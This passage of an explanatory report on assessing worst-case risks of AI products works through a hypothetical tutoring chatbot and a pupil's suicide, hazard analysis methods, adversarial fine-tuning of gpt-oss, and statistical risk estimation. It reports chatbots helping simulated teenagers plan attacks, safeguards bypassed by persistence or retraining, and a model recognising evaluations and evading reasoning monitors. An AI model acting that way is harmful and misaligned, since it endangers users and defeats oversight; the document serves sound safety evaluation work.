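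The next step is to establish who controls what. The school decides which pupils get accounts. The company chooses the underlying model, writes its instructions and installs updates. The chatbot influences the pupil through its replies. The company and the school get very little information back, because the company sees mainly ratings and complaints, and the school doesn't know what pupils discuss at night. The most serious unsafe action is an omission, in which a pupil talks about wanting to die and the chatbot doesn't direct them to an adult or a helpline.

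The reviewer can now expand the earlier sketch of a suicidal pupil into a full scenario, giving a reason to believe each step and identifying a point where someone could interrupt it.

| Step | Why it is realistic | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A school gives a fifteen-year-old an account that works at home at any hour | This is normal use of the product | Limits on late use, which would also affect pupils who study late |
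| 2. Over several weeks the pupil begins to confide in the chatbot, which replies warmly | Overreliance or misleadingly human design was the main failure in 146 of the 1,331 recorded incidents involving children | The chatbot keeps to schoolwork and suggests people to talk to |
| 3. The company installs a new model that agrees with users more readily | OpenAI released such an update in April 2025 | Tests with conversations about distress before every update |
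| 4. The pupil hints at wanting to die, and the filter misses it | Hints are harder to detect than explicit statements | A filter that considers the whole conversation |
| 5. The chatbot agrees that things look hopeless and doesn't mention a helpline | Incident databases contain similar conversations | A fixed reply with a helpline whenever the filter detects danger |
| 6. No adult finds out | The pupil is alone with a private phone | An alert to trained school staff whenever the filter detects danger |
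| 7. The pupil attempts suicide and dies | The pupil was already in distress, and nobody intervened | Help from family, friends or emergency services |

The chatbot only has to have made the death more likely, and there can be other causes. It could have done so by deepening the pupil's despair or by taking the place of someone who would have helped.

The company could point to several safeguards, but the fixed reply and the alert to school staff both depend on the filter. If the filter misses the hint, the pupil gets no helpline and the school gets no alert. The reviewer should therefore look for protection that works without the filter, such as testing every update or having trained staff read a sample of conversations with suitable privacy protections.

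*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists other strategies that don't require knowing the probability of an accident. One is to design a system so that it fails safely. The tutor could switch to answering only questions about schoolwork whenever its filter stopped running, although this would not help if the filter was running but missed a hint. Another strategy is to divide a system into compartments so that damage can't spread. The company could install each update for a small group of pupils first.

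Finally, the reviewer places the tutor on the criticality matrix. The potential for harm is high, because a death falls into the most serious of the four severity classes that Khlaaf uses. Dependence is harder to judge. Switchability is good in principle, because a pupil can close the app and ask a teacher, but a pupil who has come to rely on the chatbot for company may not want to. No human checks its replies before the pupil reads them. Redress is very weak, since the pupil may not recognise that a reply is harmful, and nobody can reverse a death. Assuming the worst on each point, the reviewer puts the tutor in the corner with high harm potential and high dependence. In the classification by Krafft and colleagues, it probably belongs in class 3, alongside breast cancer detection.

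The comparison has limits, because the matrix is meant for systems that make decisions for or about people, and the tutor mostly talks to them. But the reason given for strict control in class 3 still applies. The possible harm is severe, and the people affected may not notice that the system is working against their interests.

Adding safeguards won't necessarily move the tutor along both axes. If trained staff reviewed dangerous conversations promptly, human oversight would improve and dependence would fall, but a death would still be possible if they missed something. To lower the harm potential, the company would have to interrupt the chain of events near its beginning, for example by reliably restricting the tutor to schoolwork. The company has to test whether such a restriction holds when a determined teenager tries to get around it.

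### Plausibility and when to stop

A vivid story can seem plausible just because it has a lot of detail. Five questions help to separate a plausible worst case from a merely imaginable one:

1. Has each step happened with a similar product, or can testers make it happen?
2. Do the people in the scenario behave as such people often do?
3. Can all the steps happen to the same person, in this order?
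4. How many independent pieces of bad luck does the scenario need?
5. Would the harm be less likely or less severe without the AI system?

The tutor's scenario passes fairly well. Its least certain part is the link between the chatbot's reply and the death, because a distressed pupil might have attempted suicide anyway. The takeover scenario, in which the chatbot gains control of the school's network and then the power grid, fails at the first question because a tutor that can only exchange text with pupils has no access to either. If the company later let the chatbot run programs on school computers, the reviewer would have to ask that question again.

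The fourth question needs care, because reactor engineers who counted failures dismissed the combinations most likely to melt a core. One event may be enough to produce a scenario with five failures if the failures share a cause, as those of the tutor's filter, fixed reply and alert do.

The first question also applies to what people do after the AI produces its output, which is where the warnings about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections were weakest. EU product safety authorities similarly describe injuries step by step, and later give each step a probability. At this stage, though, the reviewer only has to reject steps that couldn't realistically happen.

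The reviewer could search for scenarios indefinitely and so needs a rule for stopping. One plausible scenario that ends in death is enough to show that the tutor has high harm potential. More scenarios of the same severity are worth writing only if they reveal a need for another safeguard. The reviewer can also stop adding detail to a scenario once more detail wouldn't affect its severity, its plausibility or the choice of safeguards.

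A reviewer needs to search longer before calling a product low-harm, because failing to think of a serious scenario may only mean that they haven't looked hard enough. A reasonable rule is to continue until two successive rounds, each with a new source of ideas, have produced no hazard that would raise the severity class. The reviewer should also record who took part and which sources they used, so that others can see what the label is based on.

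The work can be manageable even for a small company. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to each of three stages in the life of an image generator. The six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours each, or about 60 to 72 hours in total, excluding interviews with experts and meetings with artists. The team didn't attempt a complete analysis and had little information about the model, but they still found a wide range of social and ethical hazards.

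### Hazards that nobody thinks of

All these methods share a weakness, because a team can list only what it can imagine. Shebl and colleagues asked two teams at English hospitals to carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports.

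*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, where the FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. The teams knew their own workplaces well, yet they missed 41% of the incidents in one study and 34% in the other. A team analyzing a new AI product could easily miss more. However, a team can miss a type of incident without missing the worst case. The incidents reported in the antibiotic study caused minor harm or none, and the teams had generally expected failures to be more severe than that.

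Checklists are the easiest remedy. *RealHarm* (2025) groups real failures of language-model products by type of hazard, such as bias, encouragement of violence, and misinformation. Misinformation accounts for more than a third of the incidents. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) presents survey participants with 14 ways an imaginary chatbot could fail, including cases where users don't properly check its work. A reviewer can go through such lists and ask what each item would mean for a fifteen-year-old using the tutor.

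Lists based on public incidents also have the same gaps as public reporting. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that this approach, unlike FMEA, begins after something has gone wrong, and that outsiders can't examine the system's components. The lists also depend on which incidents someone collected. *RealHarm* concludes that the limitations of language models are the main risk for companies that deploy them, while most of the incidents involving children came from how people had designed, deployed or governed the product. A reviewer who used only one of these collections might misjudge the main source of risk.

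People the system would affect may think of hazards that its makers don't. The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services recommends involving them early, as experts on its effect on their lives, along with representatives of staff and of people with disabilities. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists for the same reason. For the tutor, the company could ask pupils, parents, teachers and a school counsellor. It should also include people who don't use the product, since the girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that harmed them. But pupils may not want to discuss suicide or eating disorders in front of others, so the counsellor might know more about the worst cases than a workshop would reveal.

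Outside reviewers can also find failures that a team has missed, but many may not respond. When Shebl and colleagues asked 56 other health professionals to comment on the teams' work, only three did. One of them immediately noticed that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording a patient's weight and age. Companies will probably have to pay outside reviewers to get serious criticism.

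Reviewers can also ask a language model for ideas. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that developers of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, partly because both take a lot of time and expertise. It proposes letting language models do part of an STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that such a tool can itself affect safety, and applies STPA to the tool. A convincing but incomplete list from the model could lead a tired reviewer to stop too early.

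After launch, the team can compare its list with what happens. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked directly to a hospital's FMEA, so that staff can use new incidents to correct the analysis. This is valuable for common failures like omitted doses, but it is a poor way to discover a hazard whose first sign might be a pupil's death.

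Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way in which AI could cause harm, but a reviewer can roughly estimate how many hazards are still missing, using a calculation that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two people work separately on the tutor, and one lists 12 hazards and the other 10, with 6 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards. If they also found half of all the others, their 10 hazards are half of the total, so the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different hazards, so about four are missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because both people will tend to think of the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones.

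## Testing how badly a system can behave

In the tutoring chatbot's worst-case scenario, the filter misses a hint that a pupil wants to die, and the chatbot agrees that things look hopeless. Both steps are claims about how the software behaves, so testers can check them by posing as the pupil and reading the chatbot's replies.

### Looking for the maximum

An ordinary test measures how well a system usually works. The tutor's maker might collect 1,000 typical questions, grade the answers and report an average. In a worst-case test, testers look for the most harmful behaviour anyone could get out of the system, so they give one terrible reply more weight than 999 good ones.

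Persistence therefore greatly raises the chance of getting a harmful reply. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an ordinary test would report a 1% failure rate, but someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

Persistence is one form of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation made a large difference when CCDH, the non-profit that estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made, tested ChatGPT's safeguards for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of the replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old and almost never sent parents the alert that OpenAI had promised,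 failures similar to those the tutor's scenario depends on.

A worst-case test shows that a system can behave at least as badly as it did in the test, but more effort may always uncover something worse. If testers find no harmful replies, the system may be safe, or they may not have tried hard enough. A reviewer should therefore ask how long they tried, how skilled they were and what access they had. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, needed less than half a day to get popular chatbots to plan deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid. A test lasting only an hour might have missed these failures.

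### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Testers can examine a model's worst behavior much more thoroughly if they can change the model itself. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. People who have the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards, and OpenAI can't recall their copies. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these refusal rates are poor evidence of how a model will behave after an attacker has altered it.

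OpenAI's researchers therefore took the attacker's role before the release. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost none while keeping its abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

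On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer the questions. After the extra training, it scored above a rough baseline for human experts. A reviewer who tested only the released version could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The researchers then compared the altered versions with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

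| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests by the non-profit SecureBio | No better on any test |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Generally level or slightly ahead, and clearly ahead on one test | Not compared |

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is rated "High" if it could significantly expand existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss was broadly no more capable than o3, so the researchers concluded that it was below "High" too. They also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

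The cybersecurity training hardly helped. In exercises that simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. A later model could overcome those without special training in hacking, so the result is a poor guide to newer models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more harmful capability out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker could try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk, but it doesn't show how dangerous gpt-oss could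 become with better elicitation.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine the method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight as fully implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and the sixth urgent one as partly addressed.

That sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

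This matters because o3 may have been quite close. It had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, which tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures, was especially important. An early version of that test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran the models again. METR notes that o3 also fell short of experts on a newer test, so the judgement didn't depend entirely on one set of questions.

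METR worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether it should release the model. METR also didn't consider an actor with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. A nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

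### Absolute and marginal danger

The gpt-oss study addressed both the absolute risk, which is how much harm people could do with the model, and the marginal risk, which is how much its release adds to the harm they could already do with other models and tools.

A model's absolute risk can differ widely from the risk it adds to that of existing models. If ten equally dangerous models are already available, an eleventh adds almost no risk, but it is still as dangerous as the others. Small increases can also add up. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge, the best score rises by 30 points after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

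OpenAI's "High" level is partly relative, because in biology it depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with what the novice could do without it. This comparison needs a stated baseline. If developers let the baseline rise with every new model, they could keep finding that the latest one adds little.

The tutor's harm potential doesn't depend on the alternatives, since a pupil's death is just as grave if other chatbots could have contributed to it. Asking how much danger the tutor adds beyond those alternatives helps a school decide how to respond. A pupil can find a crash diet with a search engine, so withholding the tutor would do little to keep that information from them. But a search engine is much less likely to become a lonely pupil's confidant over several weeks, so the tutor's encouragement probably adds more danger than its information does.

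### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, described briefly earlier, partly makes up for the small size of a company's tests. In detail, it works as follows:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that a single reply shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Rank the queries by p. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value marks the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
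3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. In this theory, the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which is close to a straight line when plotted in these units.

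If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the line is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that come from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −ln Q(n) by the same amount.

Suppose the tutor's maker tests 1,000 messages from simulated pupils in distress. The tenth most dangerous message has a one in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the most dangerous has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces the exponent by another third at each further tenfold step.

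| Number of messages | Exponent | Chance of a harmful reply to the most dangerous message | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the company had collected only one reply to each of the 1,000 messages, it would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

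Small probabilities can also add up to a large one over many queries. If pᵢ is the chance that query i gets a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, if 100,000 pupils each send one query with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance that at least one pupil receives such a reply is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with the 86% given earlier for tests of 900 queries. Some very large misses raised the average error, but it was still smaller than that of a simpler method based on average behaviour.

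| What the method forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any single query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from a test of 1,000 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from a test of 1,000 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate it quickly. But a harmful reply could take many forms. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply with useful instructions, the method predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

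The tutor's maker would find this harder. A company that sees only the text of the replies might need to collect and grade tens of thousands of them to measure a one in 10,000 chance for a single message. The researchers also never checked a forecast for a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test, and the largest services would need to forecast well beyond that.

### Ten chatbots and a simulated teenager

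For a report called *Killer Apps*, CCDH and CNN tested whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. They used the free versions of ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). The researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, assassinations and religious bombings.

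Each scenario had four prompts. The first two suggested that the boy was considering violence, and the last two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. The researchers ran each scenario twice. Each chatbot therefore gave 72 replies to requests for help, for a total of 720, the number given in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

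| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of replies |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in 96% |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika and Character.AI | Assisted in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged violence in 12%. The title quotes DeepSeek's farewell to a user who had asked about rifles. The percentages are imprecise because each chatbot gave only 72 replies. Even if the replies were independent, ChatGPT's true rate could be from about 50% to 72%. However, the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too wide to be due to chance.

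Gizmodo describes My AI as little more than a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI refused more than half of the requests, while ChatGPT assisted with most of them. A company that builds on someone else's model can apparently make it safer, and presumably more dangerous too. This is another reason to test the finished tutor as well as its underlying model.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model, and Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Google's point is a fair reason not to apply the percentages to newer versions, but it doesn't undermine the result for the version people were using at the time.

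The test was not extreme, because the boys made their intentions fairly obvious. A determined attacker who hid the purpose might have got more help. But a school map or the address of a gun shop is often easy to find elsewhere, so some of the replies that CCDH counted as assistance added little to what the user could already do. Kaun (2026), writing as CCDH's head of public affairs, stresses in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that most chatbots failed to connect the prompts into an obvious plan. This is a more serious failure than providing any single fact.

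Accounts of the test differ on whether the chatbots encouraged violence. Kaun writes that in most cases they both gave harmful information and encouraged violence, while SOFX reports that only Character.AI explicitly encouraged it. The two may be using different definitions of encouragement. Until that is clear, the figures for practical help are safer to use.

### From a test to real use

The CCDH test measured how often chatbots helped once a teenager had hinted at violence and asked for help, but not how many teenagers do this or how often the help makes an attack possible or more deadly. At a rate of three-quarters, 75 teenagers a year would get help if 100 had such conversations, and 7,500 would if 10,000 did.

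Real cases show that people use chatbots this way. Finnish court records describe a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before he injured three classmates in May 2025. In Canada, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer eight months earlier over concerns about violence, but had not told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

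The Canadian case shows that a company can sometimes detect such conversations. A count of them, like OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal plans, would give a much better idea of how common they are than another test would. Meta says it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, but it also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it's unclear how many of these involved its chatbot.

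### Why a reassuring test can be wrong

A test result applies to one version of a product and to the methods testers had at the time. Better methods may later bring out behaviour that the first testers missed. Wallace and colleagues didn't let models divide work among several agents in their gpt-oss study, though they mention that other researchers have improved models' performance this way.

New versions can also behave worse. CCDH put the same questions to two generations of ChatGPT, again posing as 13-year-olds. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) records that harmful replies rose from 43% to 53% with the newer model, which OpenAI had described as safer. The tutor's maker should therefore repeat its tests even when an update is meant to improve safety.

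A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This evasion makes the problem harder to correct, because testers often check the written reasoning for signs that a model suspects a test.

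A model that recognizes a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that is more careful during tests will look safer than it is, and one that hides its abilities will look less capable. But a model that takes a conversation for fiction might give a reply it would refuse to give a real person. Training a model to score as high as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, probably makes hidden abilities easier to find, but it doesn't show how the released version treats ordinary users. For the tutor, the company could compare test results with the staff reviews of real conversations suggested earlier. If the chatbot is noticeably kinder to simulated pupils than to real ones, the test results are too optimistic.

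Finally, tests, like lists of hazards, cover only what somebody has thought of. CCDH's scenarios all began with a boy who was already considering violence, so they couldn't show whether a chatbot might lead someone towards it. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes a test by the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand. The test examines how 11 chatbots respond to people who bring them a grievance, and whether the conversation could radicalise those people. Jankowicz writes that almost nobody else measures this risk.

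The tests of the tutor have a similar gap. A test with four prompts can check whether the chatbot responds properly to a pupil in crisis, but not whether weeks of friendly conversation have made a pupil less likely to confide in anyone else. To study that, the company would have to follow real pupils over time, with their and their parents' consent, and compare them with pupils who don't use the tutor.

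## Estimating how likely the worst case is

Testers can measure how often the tutoring chatbot agrees with a despairing pupil, but that is only one step in the scenario that ends with the pupil's death. To find the probability of the whole scenario, a reviewer must also estimate how often pupils confide in the chatbot and how often no adult notices. Analysts usually estimate such steps separately and then combine the estimates, often with experts' help.

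### Why severity alone can't settle a decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor's maker could halve the chance of a death by spending $200,000 a year on trained staff to read risky conversations, and that it values preventing a death at $10 million. If the chance of a death is 10% a year, the staff reduce it by five percentage points, which is worth $500,000. If the chance is one in 1,000, the worst case is the same, but the staff's work is worth only $5,000, and the company could probably protect pupils better by spending the money on something else.

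The cost and the benefit balance when the chance of a death is 4% a year, so the company only needs to know whether the actual chance is above or below that.

Deciding whether to release the tutor raises the same problem, because withholding it also has a worst case. A pupil who would have confided only in it might never hear about a helpline. Both worst cases end in a death, so a school can't choose between them by comparing severity.

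Touzet and colleagues describe six levels of risk analysis that Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. Identifying the worst case is only the second. The figures for the tutor are again invented.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example from the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard | The chatbot tends to agree with pupils |
| 1 | The worst case | A pupil dies |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit on the damage to the groups most at risk | At most three deaths a year among pupils who confide in it |
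| 3 | A single best estimate | 0.03 deaths a year |
| 4 | A curve showing how likely each amount of harm is | A 2% chance of at least one death, and a 0.1% chance of at least five |
| 5 | Several such curves, showing how far experts or data disagree | One expert puts the chance of a death at 0.5%, another at 10% |

### Multiplying the steps

In risk modelling, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, the analyst gives each step of the finished scenario a probability. Past incidents or tests can supply some of these figures, and experts estimate the rest.

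If every step is necessary, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Each one must be conditional, which means that it applies only to cases in which all the earlier steps have already happened. For a scenario with five steps at 50% each, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%

A scenario can be improbable even if no single step is surprising. Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. A five-step scenario has a probability of about 1% if each step has a probability of 40%, and about 8% if each has a probability of 60%.

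A much larger error comes from treating connected steps as independent. Suppose the tutor's filter, its fixed reply and its alert to school staff each fail one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives a one in 1,000 chance that they all fail. But the reply and the alert both depend on the filter, so all three fail whenever the filter does, and the correct chance is one in ten, a hundred times higher. Touzet and colleagues give a similar warning about phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get into a system. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so an analyst who treats the next attempt as independent of the earlier ones will underestimate its chance of success.

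The analyst also has to say what the probability refers to. If 3% were the chance of a death for each of the 300 pupils who tell the chatbot something dangerous, the company should expect about nine deaths. It would almost certainly have heard about some of them, so hearing of none would show that the estimates were too high. If 3% were the chance of one death among all pupils in a year, six months without a death would be only weak evidence that it was too high.

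Analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation to show how uncertain the overall probability is. They give each step a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A computer then picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible results.

### Adding the routes

Most serious harms can happen in more than one way. A pupil might die after the chatbot deepened their despair, encouraged a crash diet or praised a dangerous stunt. For two independent routes, A and B, the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is

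P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If two independent routes to harm each have a 3.125% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 6.2%. With 20 such routes, the chance that none happens is 0.96875^20, or 53%, so the chance of harm is 47%, even though each route is unlikely on its own.

The total chance of harm depends on how the routes are related. It would be 3% if all 20 always happened together, and 63% if no two could ever happen together. A reviewer who describes the same filter failure in 20 different ways has found only one route.

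*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack, also distinguishes cases where an attacker can try several techniques from cases where there is time for only one. If two independent techniques each work half the time, an attacker who can try both has a 75% chance of success, compared with 50% for an attacker who must choose one.

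### What security experts estimated

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot by some of the same researchers, examined one step of an attack on a large American company. In the attack, criminals get into its systems with a carefully targeted email, install malware, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that the malware step would succeed with an AI model's help. The researchers told them to start from 25%, professional forecasters' estimate for criminals without AI.

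The researchers described each hypothetical model by the hardest puzzle it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For each of five puzzles, the experts read a description and wrote down an estimate. They then saw the other estimates in their group, discussed them for five minutes and gave a final figure. Of the 20 experts invited, seven completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding the question. These are the final estimates of the other five:

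| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

For the hardest puzzle, the mean estimate is 58%, but nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that neat puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The groups talked separately, which may have widened the gap. On the four-hour puzzle, one member of Group A first said 40%, close to Group B's figures, and moved to 55% after the discussion.

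An average hides this disagreement, whereas the top level of Paté-Cornell's ladder would show it as two separate curves. Researchers can also use the split to decide what to investigate next, which is whether success at puzzles carries over to real attacks. The percentages themselves are weak evidence because there were so few experts and they had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. Some participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty raised their estimates.

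The later study was more thorough. Nine of the 43 experts whom the researchers approached estimated ten factors in a ransomware attack on a small business. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasons online and gave a second set of estimates.

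The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average didn't reliably give wider ranges, which suggests that some were too sure of themselves. One gave a figure for a factor that was a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account.

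The researchers also had a language model play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was much smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about this approach on the forum LessWrong, suggested that asking experts directly about the total damage would be more informative. The factors affect each other, since the number of attacks could rise sharply once attacks become very profitable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts directly how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. Direct questions are quicker, but if one expert answers $1 million and another $1 billion, nobody can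 tell which step they disagree about. A reviewer could ask for both kinds of estimate and look into any large difference between them.

Suitable experts are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can base their judgement on decades of recorded incidents, while estimates about biological weapons depend far more on opinion. Estimates for the tutor fall somewhere in between. A school counsellor may know how often distressed pupils hide their feelings from adults, but nobody has long experience of pupils confiding in chatbots.

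### How vivid stories distort estimates

Adding a necessary step to a scenario can only make it less likely, but it often makes the story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. When they asked 142 students which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

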